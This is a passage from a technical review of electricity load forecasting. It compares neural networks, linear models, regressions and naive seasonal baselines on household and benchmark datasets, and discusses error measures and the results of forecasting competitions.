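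The repeated week beat the average of past weeks in only 30 homes when the measure allowed no shifts, and in only 46 when it allowed them. The double penalty therefore explains more than half of the repeated week's losses to a flat line, but hardly any of its losses to the average of past weeks.

The adjusted measure depends on the choice of $w$, and a large value gives good scores to forecasts whose peaks match the real ones only by chance. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) found very little progress in designing reliable scores for household forecasts, and most studies still use the ordinary measures.

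### How MAPE reverses the ranking

The same evening shows why the London networks win on squared error but lose on MAPE. In this example, cooking starts at 18:00, 19:00 or 20:00, with a 50% chance of the same hour as the day before and a 25% chance of each of the other two. The table gives the average errors of three forecasts over the three hours.

| Forecast | MSE | MAE (kW) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
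| Repeat yesterday | 1.33 | 0.67 | 182% |
| Expected load: 1.2 kW at yesterday's cooking hour, 0.7 kW at the other two | 0.83 | 0.83 | 227% |
| Flat line at 0.2 kW | 1.33 | 0.67 | 30% |

Repeating yesterday makes no errors on half of the evenings and two errors on the other half. The flat line makes one error every evening, so the two forecasts have the same MSE and MAE.

Forecasting the expected load minimises squared error, the loss used to train the London networks. This forecast spreads the peak over all three hours, so it is too low when the home is cooking and too high when it is not, but it is never wrong by 2 kW. In this example it has the lowest MSE of the three forecasts and the highest MAPE.

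MAPE heavily penalizes high forecasts in quiet hours. A forecast of 0.7 kW for an actual load of 0.2 kW is wrong by 250 percent, while a forecast that is too low is wrong by at most 100 percent. This pushes the best forecast for MAPE below the median. If the load is 1 kW on six evenings out of ten and 0.1 kW on the other four, always forecasting the median of 1 kW gives a MAPE of 360 percent, while always forecasting 0.1 kW gives 54 percent.

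The daily rule has an advantage here because its forecasts are real past loads, which are mostly low because a home uses little electricity in most hours. The example exaggerates this advantage, since the rule also has the lower MAE, which it did not have in London. Real load varies in many small ways as well as in spikes, and smoothing out those small variations reduces absolute error too.

Kavoosighafi and colleagues dismiss the rule's lower MAPE as an artefact of hours with low consumption. They are right about the cause, but the result is too consistent to be an accident. Even with four weeks of input, when the networks' squared error had fallen by more than a fifth, their lowest MAPE was 0.819, still above the rule's 0.721. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* provides direct evidence that training on squared error produces high forecasts for homes. Neupane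 (2026) trained decision-tree models on the consumption of Iraqi homes, and 57 percent of the actual values fell below the forecast when the models were trained on squared error, compared with 51 percent when they were trained on absolute error.

The London networks' forecasts are thus probably too high in most quiet hours. For most purposes, an error of 0.2 kW in the middle of the night hardly matters, however large the percentage. MAE and RMSE better reflect how much errors matter, and on both measures the networks beat a forecast that repeats yesterday's load. Retraining the same networks on absolute error would show how much of the MAPE gap comes from the training objective, but the study did not include this test.

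The artefact explanation would be much stronger if the MAPEs really are in thousands. An average that large can only come from hours when the recorded load is almost zero and the calculation divides by a tiny constant. The rule could then have the lower error just by repeating the zeros of an empty or disconnected home.

The daily rule also beat all nine networks on the Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two curves. Kavoosighafi and colleagues attribute SARIMA's good score on this measure to its smooth forecasts. That can't explain why the daily rule scores well, because its forecasts are as jagged as the load. But the networks' scores rise and fall erratically as the input window gets longer, and the networks beat the rule when given four weeks of input, so the Fréchet distance is weak evidence for either side.

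### How much of the gain needs a network

A forecaster in London can improve on the daily rule without a network by adding $r$ times yesterday's deviation from the average load to that average, as in the calculation for Portugal. The MSE is then $V(1-r^2)$. With the London values of 0.394 for $V$ and 0.70 for $r$, the MSE is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the daily rule and 0.165 for the best network with a 24-hour window. This forecast would achieve about half of the best network's improvement using only the average load and $r$, both estimated from past data. The calculation assumes that both stay the same in the test period.

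With a week of input, the linear model DLinear was nearly as accurate as the best network, with a relative RMSE of 0.76 compared with 0.74. In London, the nine networks differed so little that, for a randomly chosen forecast, the chance of one having a larger error than another was always between 47 and 53 percent.

Averaging several days also helps. Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting*, forecast the hourly load of more than 300 German and British homes. They rejected MAPE because many loads were near zero, and used the MAE after putting all homes on a common scale. Their baseline was the average load at the same hour over the last one, four or seven days, where the one-day version is the daily rule.

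| Forecast for the next 24 hours | MAE | Relative to the daily rule |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Mean of four days | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Mean of seven days | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| iTransformer, one week of input | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| TFT, one week of input | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Standard transformer, one week of input | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| PatchTST, one week of input | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Best pre-trained models, one week of input | 0.47 | 0.73 |

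Two of the four networks that Meyer and colleagues trained on these homes forecast less accurately than a seven-day mean. All four used default settings, so tuning might have changed that. PatchTST beat the mean by 9 percent and the daily rule by 22 percent.

The gap between the best models and the averages was narrower on the adjusted error measure of Haben and colleagues, which was set to count a peak forecast up to one hour early or late as nearly right. In the homes from Lower Saxony, the standard transformer had a lower MAE than the averages (0.556 against 0.572) but a higher adjusted error (2.14 against 2.07).

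### Daily totals in Erbil

A forecast of a home's total daily consumption avoids the double penalty within the day, because the total is the same whenever the cooking takes place. Neupane tested such forecasts on 38 homes in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, using meter readings from May 2020 to June 2025. On each of 48 Sundays in the last year of readings, 24 model configurations forecast the next 30 days for every home. The baseline repeated the last known value for the same weekday.

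The table gives errors relative to this weekly rule, as geometric means over the 38 homes. Geometric means keep a few homes that are very hard to forecast from dominating the result.

| Method | Next day | Days 1 to 7 | Days 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pre-trained) | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| XGBoost | 0.768 | 0.796 | 0.809 |
| N-HiTS | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
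| TFT | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.880 |
| Repeat the last day | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

The best models had 20 to 25 percent less error than the weekly rule and beat it in all 38 homes. Chronos-2, a foundation model not trained on these homes, was the most accurate for the next day. N-HiTS, a relative of N-BEATS that works at several time resolutions, was the best of the four networks Neupane trained on the Erbil data, but it did slightly worse on average than exponential smoothing.

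Exponential smoothing is a form of averaging. In its simplest version, it keeps an estimate of the current level of consumption and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new value:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, yesterday gets a weight of 20 percent, the day before 16 percent, the day before that 12.8 percent, and so on. The version in the test could also include a trend and a weekly pattern.

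The comparison slightly favours exponential smoothing, because Neupane refitted it every four weeks but trained the networks only once, before the test year. The networks could still follow changes in the level of demand, because they received the latest 120 days as input. They had little training data, about 1,320 days for each of 38 homes.

### What averaging can explain in Erbil

Erbil's weekly cycle is weak. Consumption on Fridays, the main day of the weekend, is only about 6 percent above average, and repeating the last day is as accurate as repeating the last week. A forecaster can therefore average the last seven days without matching weekdays. If each day's consumption is a steady level plus independent noise, the calculation in the first section gives a seven-day mean an RMSE 0.76 times that of the weekly rule. The true ratio would be a little higher, because the level in these homes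 drifts. The best model's ratio was 0.746 for the next day and 0.780 over the week, so averaging alone could account for nearly all of the 20 to 25 percent gain. Neupane did not test a plain seven-day mean.

LightGBM, another decision-tree model, relied mostly on the mean of the last seven days, which accounted for 75 percent of the total reduction in training error attributed to its inputs. Individual past days accounted for 6 percent. In Neupane's example forecasts for three homes, all the leading models predicted an almost flat line at the recent level, while the weekly rule repeated every spike from the previous week.

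### A baseline with a MASE below 1

Neupane also reports MASE, scaled by the weekly rule's error on the data before the test. Over the first seven days, the weekly rule's own MASE is 0.861, which is below 1, as the baseline's was for the Australian beer data in the first section.

The seasonal naive rule has a MASE of 0.861, rather than 1, because consumption varied less in the test year than in the four years before it. MASE divides test errors by the rule's errors in those earlier years, which were larger, so every model's score falls by the same proportion. Chronos-2's MASE of 0.673 is 0.78 times the rule's, an improvement of 22 percent. Comparing it with 1 would overstate the improvement as 33 percent.

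The distortion is reversed when the test period is more volatile. The weekly rule's MASE was above 1 from December to March, so a model with a MASE of 1 in those months would have beaten it.

### Weather data that made the forecasts worse

Neupane ran seven models with and without the recorded weather for the forecast days, and all seven were less accurate with it. Over the first seven days, adding it raised the MASE from 0.673 to 0.689 for Chronos-2, from 0.691 to 0.770 for N-HiTS and from 0.722 to 0.781 for the TFT. With weather, the TFT failed to beat the weekly rule in six of the 38 homes.

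That would be surprising if the weather data were sound, because consumption in these homes rises clearly in cold weather. But on 68 percent of the dates, at least one temperature value also appears on two or more other dates. The daily mean temperatures have eight or more decimal places, so independent measurements should almost never match. The affected dates form three blocks of about a year each, and the last covers nearly the whole test period. Someone most likely filled gaps in the record by reusing one year's weather. The models would then have received the wrong year's temperatures, and those that relied on them most would have lost the most accuracy.

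The experiment therefore can't show whether weather data helps forecast household demand in Erbil. Accurate temperature forecasts might have helped most at the start of the heating season. Consumption jumped at the beginning of December 2024, and no model predicted the jump. The MASE of an ensemble of seven models rose from 0.49 for forecasts made on 24 November to 1.17 for those made a week later. The weekly rule had its worst week in early March, when it repeated the previous week's heating demand although the weather had warmed up.

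## The Electricity dataset used in machine-learning papers

Researchers usually test new forecasting networks on the Electricity dataset, which holds the loads of a Portuguese supplier's customers, and seldom on homes like those in London or Erbil. The original dataset, which Lim and colleagues used for the TFT, contains quarter-hourly loads of 370 customers from 2011 to 2014. Most later papers use an hourly version that covers 2012 to 2014 and includes only the 321 customers with no missing values. Many of the customers are businesses. *Transformer Training Strategies for Forecasting Multiple Load Time Series* (Hertel, Beichter and colleagues, 2023) lists offices, factories, supermarkets, hotels and restaurants.

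*TopoPrimer* (2026) still calls this dataset the canonical benchmark for long forecasts. In the usual test, a model trains on the first 70 percent of the hours, uses the next 10 percent for validation and forecasts the last 20 percent, roughly the last seven months of 2014. Researchers first standardise each customer's load by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. The model then forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 hours from every hour of the test period. The score is the mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE) over all customers and hours, and papers usually report the MAE too. Forecasting each customer's average load at every hour would give an MSE of about 1, if load varied as much in the test months as in training.

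Forecasting on the Electricity dataset is a different task from day-ahead forecasting. Even in the shortest version, three quarters of the forecast hours are more than a day away, and the longest version runs to 30 days. The dataset contains no weather data. Standardising each customer's demand gives a restaurant as much weight as a factory, which suits a comparison of methods but not a supplier who pays for errors by the megawatt-hour. Squared scores also make improvements look larger, since a 25 percent reduction in MSE is only a 13 percent reduction in RMSE.

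### A repeated week against Informer

Informer, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation on long inputs, won a best-paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021. Its published comparison included ARIMA, the regression model Prophet, several other transformers, and recurrent networks such as DeepAR, but no seasonal naive forecast.

Cui, Xie and Zheng (2021), in *Historical Inertia*, added a baseline close to the seasonal naive one. It repeats the most recent load over a period as long as the forecast, so a two-day forecast copies the last two days. They used Informer's split of the data, which differs from the usual one.

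| Forecast length | MSE, copied load | MSE, Informer | MAE, copied load | MAE, Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.328 | 0.344 | 0.329 | 0.393 |
| 7 days | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.279 | 0.424 |
| 14 days | 0.247 | 0.381 | 0.312 | 0.431 |
| 30 days | 0.469 | 0.406 | 0.439 | 0.443 |
| 40 days | 0.518 | 0.460 | 0.471 | 0.548 |

At seven days, the copied load is the weekly seasonal naive forecast, and Informer's RMSE was 32 percent higher than that forecast's. Informer had the lower MSE at 30 and 40 days, but neither is a whole number of weeks. Copying the load from 30 days earlier, for example, uses a Saturday's demand to predict a Monday's. A proper weekly rule would keep repeating the last known week, but Cui and colleagues did not test this.

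The other transformer papers of the time had a similar gap. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, point out that every non-transformer baseline in those papers built its long forecasts step by step from its own earlier predictions, which lets errors accumulate. A seasonal naive forecast doesn't fit that description, because it copies only measured values. Later papers mostly compared new networks with older ones. *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE* (2023), for example, compared its model with several transformers and a linear model. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) surveyed about 35 small forecasting models in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* and wrote that seasonal naive forecasts are "almost never reported" on these datasets.

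### DLinear and the Repeat baseline

That linear model was DLinear, which Zeng and colleagues introduced to question whether transformers were worth using. It takes a 25-hour moving average of the look-back window, passes the average and the remainder through separate linear layers, and adds the results. The model is still equivalent to one linear layer. All 321 customers share the same weights.

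These are the MSEs that Zeng and colleagues reported:

| Method | 96 hours | 192 hours | 336 hours | 720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.169 | 0.203 |
| FEDformer | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| Autoformer | 0.201 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.254 |
| Informer | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.373 |
| Repeat | 1.588 | 1.595 | 1.617 | 1.647 |

DLinear's RMSE was 9 to 15 percent lower than that of FEDformer, the best transformer in the comparison. Autoformer and FEDformer both separate the trend from the seasonal pattern inside the network, so they were designed to account for cycles.

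Repeat, the simple baseline, copies the last known value to every time step of the forecast. It suits some of the other datasets in the study, such as daily exchange rates, where its MSE over a 96-day horizon was 0.081, against 0.148 for FEDformer. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, and Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the last value is the best possible forecast for a random walk. Zeng and colleagues themselves noted that Repeat does badly on seasonal data such as electricity.

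A daily load curve shows how badly. Suppose a supermarket uses 20 kW from midnight to 06:00, 50 kW until noon, 60 kW until 18:00 and 40 kW until midnight, and does so every day. Repeat's error over the following days depends on when the forecast starts:

| Last known load | Repeat's forecast for every hour | MSE (kW²) |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 20 kW | 725 |
| Morning | 50 kW | 275 |
| Afternoon | 60 kW | 525 |
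| Evening | 40 kW | 225 |
| Average over all starting hours | | 438 |

Forecasting the average load of 42.5 kW for every hour gives an MSE of 219, exactly half that of Repeat. The factor of two is general, because over whole cycles Repeat's error is in effect the difference between the loads at two randomly chosen hours. The daily rule makes no error here.

Repeat's scores on the real data, around 1.6, are therefore probably worse than a flat line at each customer's average. At 96 hours, DLinear appears to cut squared error by 91 percent compared with Repeat, but by 35 percent compared with a forecast that reuses last week's load. *IND-Eval* (2026), a newer benchmark, found a smaller gap between the two naive rules. On its Electricity tasks, repeating the last value gave, on average, about twice the scaled error of the seasonal naive forecast. But that average includes daily and weekly data,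 on which the benchmark's two rules are identical.

### The weekly rule on the usual test

Hertel and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in 2023, a weekly rule scored on the standard split and in the standard units, so its scores can be compared with the published ones. In the table, the daily rule's score comes from Ait Yahia and colleagues, and Repeat's comes from Zeng and colleagues. Relative error is each method's error divided by the weekly rule's. Informer and FEDformer have slightly different scores here than in the previous table because the two studies used different runs or versions of the models.

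| Method | MSE, 24 h | MSE, 96 h | Relative RMSE, 24 h | Relative RMSE, 96 h | Relative MAE, 24 h | Relative MAE, 96 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | – | 1.588 | – | 2.72 | – | 3.39 |
| Daily rule | – | 0.321 | – | 1.22 | – | – |
| Weekly rule | 0.214 | 0.214 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Informer | 0.305 | 0.320 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Autoformer | 0.166 | 0.201 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
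| FEDformer | 0.164 | 0.183 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Linear model of Zeng and colleagues | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| PatchTST | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Plain transformer, one model for all customers | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Informer had a larger MAE and RMSE than a forecast that repeats the previous week. Autoformer and FEDformer had a larger MAE than this baseline but a smaller RMSE, so the statement by Hertel and colleagues that such models "do not beat" it holds only for MAE. As in London, the results probably differ by measure because the models were trained on squared error.

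The 24-hour column is the closest to a day-ahead forecast. At that horizon, the best network had about a third less error than the weekly rule. Most of that gain did not need a deep network, since the linear model reduced error by 25 to 28 percent. The transformer's RMSE ratio of 0.65 is below the 0.71 that the exact weekly profile would reach under the first section's assumptions, so the transformer probably used recent days to predict some of the deviation from that profile. At 96 hours, its ratio of 0.77 is no better than a mean of eight past weeks would achieve under the same assumptions.

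The 720-hour results don't show how well the weekly rule performs on month-long forecasts, because Hertel and colleagues switched to a lag of one month at that horizon. The MSE jumped to 0.490, probably because the weekdays no longer matched. Cui and colleagues' two-week copy scored 0.247, so repeating the last week might have come close to FEDformer's 0.246.

### Window length and shared weights

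DLinear beat the early transformers, which looked like evidence against attention. Zeng and colleagues argued that attention loses information about the order of its inputs. To support this, they replaced Informer's parts with simpler ones until only a linear layer was left. That layer was far more accurate than the full network on exchange rates and one dataset from electrical transformer stations.

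However, the models compared on Electricity differed in input length as well as architecture. The linear models received 336 hours of input and the transformers only 96. In a four-day forecast from a 96-hour window, the input includes the same hour of the previous week only for the hours of the last day. In *CycleNet*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) later ran DLinear with a 96-hour window and got an MSE of 0.195, almost the same as FEDformer's 0.193. The longer window therefore accounts for all of DLinear's lead at that horizon. Zeng and colleagues used unequal windows because the transformers they tested did not improve with more input, and they wanted each model at its best.

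Hertel and colleagues' results suggest that those transformers didn't benefit from a second week because of how researchers had trained them. Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer take in the loads of all 321 customers and forecast them jointly. Researchers can instead train a separate network for each customer, or one shared network that forecasts any single customer from that customer's own past. With the same plain transformer design, the MAE at 96 hours was 0.384 for the joint network, 0.289 for separate networks and 0.225 for the shared one.

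The joint network is trained on about two years of data and can fit chance relationships between a hotel's demand and a factory's. The shared network has 321 times as many examples, and it kept improving until its window reached two weeks. DLinear also shared its weights across customers. On this dataset, at least, attention was not the problem.

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, had reached a similar position. It was the first strong reply to Zeng and colleagues. PatchTST forecasts each customer separately with shared weights, and its attention layers work on short stretches of load instead of single hours. It generally beat DLinear, most clearly on large datasets such as Electricity. At 96 hours, its RMSE was 4 percent lower than DLinear's, a much smaller improvement than either model made over FEDformer.

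### CycleNet: one learned week plus a remainder

CycleNet makes the weekly pattern an explicit part of the model. It stores 168 numbers for each customer, one per hour of the week, which start at zero and change during training like any other weights. Write $q_{(s)}$ for the number belonging to the hour of the week in which time $s$ falls. The simplest version forecasts

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = q_{(t+h)} + b_h + \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{h,j}\left(x_{t-L+j} - q_{(t-L+j)}\right)$$

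The model subtracts the learned weekly profile from the look-back window, forecasts the remainder with a linear layer, and adds the profile back. An optional step rescales each window by its own average and spread, so the forecast follows the customer's recent level. If all $w$ and $b$ are zero, the forecast is just the weekly profile. A suitable weight on yesterday's remainder makes it the profile-plus-deviation forecast from the calculation for Portugal.

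Any network can take the place of the linear layer. Lin and colleagues compared five, with a 96-hour window and a 96-hour forecast:

| Network for the remainder | MSE without the learned week | MSE with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| DLinear | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| MLP | 0.175 | 0.136 |
| PatchTST | 0.168 | 0.136 |
| iTransformer | 0.148 | 0.136 |

Adding a learned weekly pattern almost eliminates the differences between the networks. An MLP with this pattern matches both transformers with it, and a linear layer with it beats both transformers without it. With a four-day window, most of the difference between these architectures had come from how well they made up for the missing weekly pattern.

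The length of the cycle matters too. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the linear version had an MSE of 0.197 with no cycle, 0.195 with a 24-hour cycle and 0.142 with a 168-hour cycle. Four days of input already show the daily pattern but not the full weekly one. A longer input window supplies much of the same information as the weekly cycle. With 336 hours of input, adding the learned weekly cycle to a linear model lowered its average MSE over the four horizons only from 0.167 to 0.157.

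Repeating last week's demand seems to achieve most of the error reduction that the trained models do. If a flat line at each customer's average has a squared error of about 1, repeating last week removes 79 percent of that error at 96 hours, the linear CycleNet removes 86 percent, and the best transformer in the earlier table removes 87 percent.

Ait Yahia and colleagues tested an even simpler model. It takes 30 days of input and forecasts each hour only from the same hour on those days, after subtracting the 30-day average. A four-day forecast needs $4 \times 30 = 120$ weights, which all hours and customers share, and a formula gives their best values directly. This weighted average of past days scored 0.140, the same as DLinear. A linear layer that uses every hour of the 30 days has 69,120 weights and scored 0.133. The best transformers' RMSE at four days is only about 5 percent lower than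 the weighted average's.

### Does any architecture lead?

The look-back window still distorts rankings. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) criticises the habit of comparing most models with a 96-step window, which can favour designs that cope well with short inputs. For example, the average MSE on Electricity of SparseTSF, a model much like the 120-weight average, falls from 0.222 with a 96-hour window to 0.163 with a 720-hour one.

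Six recent models, each given 720 hours of input, had average MSEs between 0.160 and 0.172. PhaseFormer, a small network whose designers ran the comparison, had the lowest error. TimeBase, which needs 214 parameters for a four-day forecast, scored 0.167, and PatchTST, which has more than a million, scored 0.169. The best and worst models differed by less than 4 percent in RMSE, and retuning or an extra week of input could easily change the order.

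Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets and found no consistent winner. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), recommends statistical tests and reproducible tuning instead of increasingly complex models. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer with simplified reference models to separate the effects of individual design choices. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that testing with fixed horizons and two average error measures can make a better score the goal instead of a better forecast.

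Researchers who favour transformers answer that the usual test leaves out the information these networks use best. In their 2026 benchmark, Hertel and colleagues cleaned the Electricity data, which left 287 customers, and added Portuguese weather and holidays. Transformers were the four most accurate of ten methods at forecasting four days ahead. Chronos-2 did best, with 10.7 percent less error than the next-best network and 23.3 percent less than a baseline that repeats the last day of the same type. Chronos-2 had an advantage because its pre-training data included the training part of this dataset. A plain transformer trained only on these customers was significantly more accurate than Chronos-2 for 39 percent of them and significantly less accurate for 14 percent.

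This supports transformers in general, but not the many new variants. Hertel and colleagues also built a transformer with optional modifications from earlier papers, including patches, convolutions and sparse attention, and used a search program to choose among them. The resulting model was less accurate than the plain design. They suggest that the extra options made good settings harder to find in 100 trials.

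## Stronger baselines from forecasting competitions and monthly demand studies

Energy forecasters give a network little credit for beating a forecast that repeats the previous week. They expect it to beat a regression on calendar variables and temperature, which utilities have long used to forecast load. In *A Naïve multiple linear regression benchmark for short term load forecasting*, Hong, Wang and Willis (2011) complained that researchers had applied dozens of techniques to load, mostly with little practical value, and that none of these served as a common benchmark. They proposed a regression developed from their work for a US utility. They called it "naïve", so a "naive benchmark" in a load forecasting paper can mean a model with hundreds of coefficients.

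*Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019) reports that a US utility put a refined version into production, and that the software package SAS Energy Forecasting includes the basic version. Tao Hong, the first author, later helped organise the field's main competitions, where the model became known as Tao's Vanilla Benchmark.

### The vanilla regression

The model forecasts the load in hour $t$ from the date, the time and the temperature $T_t$ in that hour. In the form that Cugliari, Castrillejo and colleagues programmed for the statistics language R, it is

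$$\hat{y}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \mu_m + \omega_{d,h} + f_m(T_t) + g_h(T_t)$$

$$f_m(T) = a_{m,1}T + a_{m,2}T^2 + a_{m,3}T^3, \qquad g_h(T) = b_{h,1}T + b_{h,2}T^2 + b_{h,3}T^3$$

where $m$ is the month, $d$ the day of the week and $h$ the hour of the day. After removing redundant terms, 285 coefficients remain, and ordinary least squares gives their best values directly.

The linear trend $\beta_1 t$ captures slow growth or decline in demand, and $\mu_m$ sets a level for each month. Neither gives much advantage over the weekly rule in a day-ahead forecast, because last week's load already reflects both. The regression needs them because it uses years of old data.

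The weekday-by-hour term $\omega_{d,h}$ has 168 values, one for each hour of the week, like the learned weekly cycle in CycleNet. The regression estimates each value from all the training data for that hour and weekday, so an unusual Thursday last week hardly affects the forecast for this Thursday.

The temperature terms let the model respond to tomorrow's weather, which a repeated or averaged week cannot do. A cubic curve can fall, level off and rise again, which roughly fits a grid where people heat with electricity on cold days and run air conditioning on hot ones. Each month has its own curve because warmer weather reduces heating in January but increases cooling in July. In the data that *Bridging AI and Energy Forecasting* (2023) examines, load rises clearly with temperature from May to September. Each hour also has its own curve, since people respond differently to heat at 04:00 and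 at 16:00. The model adds the two curves together, so it assumes this difference between hours is the same in every month.

Suppose the load at 18:00 last Tuesday was 5,200 MW at 8 °C, and the temperature forecast for the same hour this Tuesday is 2 °C. If the regression's fitted curves add 60 MW for each degree of cooling in that range, its forecast rises by 360 MW, while the weekly rule still forecasts 5,200 MW. Now suppose the weather is the same in both weeks, but a steelworks that used 300 MW closed ten days ago. The weekly rule accounts for the closure because last Tuesday's load already reflects it, but the regression was fitted to years when the plant was running, so it forecasts about 300 MW too much.

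The vanilla model doesn't use past load as an input, so it can't correct such an error from one day to the next. It also has no holiday marker. A common extension, the recency model, adds the temperatures of earlier hours and their moving averages, because buildings take time to cool down and warm up. *HOPS* (2025) still uses the vanilla model for comparison and also tests a version with humidity.

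### The competitions from 2012 to 2022

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012 attracted hundreds of participants, as Hong, Pinson and Fan (2013) report in *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012*. *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting* (2018) describes how the organisers ran the vanilla benchmark for 20 load zones. They fitted it with each of 11 weather stations and kept the best-fitting station for each zone. They had no temperature forecast for the week after the data ended, so they used the average temperature at the same date and hour over the past four years. This removed most of the benefit of the temperature terms, since a four-year average contains no cold snaps.

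Several entries refined the same idea. One fitted separate temperature regressions for each zone, hour, season and type of day. Another combined a smooth long-term trend, a regression with flexible temperature curves, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for short-term effects.

Teams in the 2014 competition had to forecast the range of possible loads instead of a single value. The vanilla regression can produce a range if the forecaster runs it repeatedly, each time with the temperatures of a different past year, and treats the results as possible outcomes. According to *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016), two of the top eight teams in the load track used this method, and one finished in the top three. About 100 teams took part in the qualifying match of the 2017 competition. *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017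 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2018) presents a winning entry, a regression that minimises the same quantile error as the TFT.

The BigDEAL Challenge of 2022 has the clearest count of how many teams beat a regression. In the qualifying match, 78 teams set out to forecast a year of hourly load, the height of each day's peak and the hour of the peak, given the actual temperatures for that year. Between 40 and 43 teams completed each of the three tracks, and only 14 teams beat the recency regression in at least one track (Hong and Shukla, 2022, *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results*).

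Those 14 teams went on to a final in which the task was to predict the daily peaks of three US distribution companies, this time with forecast temperatures. *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Final Leaderboard* (Hong and Shukla, 2022) lists 13 eligible teams, four of which beat the recency regression in all three tracks. The forecasting company Amperon won the track for the height of the peak, and KIT-IAI, a team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, won the tracks for its timing and shape. The organisers decided the winners by their ranks in each round, so the placings don't show the margins between teams.

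KIT-IAI was the successful neural-network entrant in the challenge. *Using conditional Invertible Neural Networks to perform mid-term peak load forecasting*, by Heidrich, Hertel and colleagues, presents the institute's approach, a network that can also run in reverse. It is trained to turn load curves into random noise, given the conditions on the day. In reverse, it turns noise into plausible load curves for a new day. Decision trees also did well. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes a high-placed entry that used LightGBM.

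These contests are weaker evidence about day-ahead forecasting than their size suggests. In the final, organisers released temperatures two months at a time, and contestants had to forecast the load for the whole period. A forecast that repeated the last known week would have relied on data up to two months old by the end. Such rules handicap any model that relies on recent load, but not a weather regression. *Energy-Arena* (2026) sets up a standing competition that is closer to daily practice. Its day-ahead load challenge has a submission deadline, which fixes what information forecasters can have, and its leaderboard averages scores over periods from one day to a year.

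### Regressions and networks in 2025 and 2026

Teams in the 2025 PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge had to forecast a year of hourly load in San Diego from the calendar and the weather, again without any load from the test year. Roy, Pyltsov and Hu (2025), in *IISE PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge 2025*, compared twelve methods on the two years of load they had for training, so the results below come from one team's own tests, not the contest's leaderboard. Their polynomial regression is related to the vanilla model and has a separate equation for each hour of the day. The figures are MAPEs in percent.

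| Method | Train on year 1, test on year 2 | Train on year 2, test on year 1 | Five tests with growing training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.5 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| MLP | 5.6 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Polynomial regression | 6.9 | 5.7 | 37,000 |
| LSTM | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| TCN | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Transformer | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| TFT | 11.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |

With a full year of training data, the regression had a lower MAPE than every network except the MLP, which beat it in one test and came within 0.1 points in the other. But in the first test the regression's RMSE was 263, against 221 for the LSTM, so it must have made some very large errors.

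The last column shows a fitted baseline failing completely. The first of these five tests has only a few months of training data, and Roy and colleagues attribute the failure to outliers and poor predictions in extreme conditions. A polynomial fitted to a mild season can give absurd values at summer temperatures because its highest-power term dominates.

*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) offers a stronger comparison. It forecasts load in New England from 2008 to 2016 and in PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, from 2019 to 2021. Each forecast is made at 10:00 the day before, using load data only up to that hour, and every model is retrained each January. These are the MAPEs, in percent, of eight of the eleven methods.

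| Method | Uses recent load | New England | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla regression | no | 3.52 | 4.45 |
| Recency regression | no | 2.89 | 3.64 |
| Boosted trees | no | 3.33 | 2.91 |
| Boosted trees with past load | yes | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Transformer with patches | yes | 1.92 | 2.63 |
| MLP | yes | 1.88 | 2.44 |
| LSTM | yes | 1.85 | 2.44 |
| Nikseresht's model | yes | 1.56 | 2.13 |

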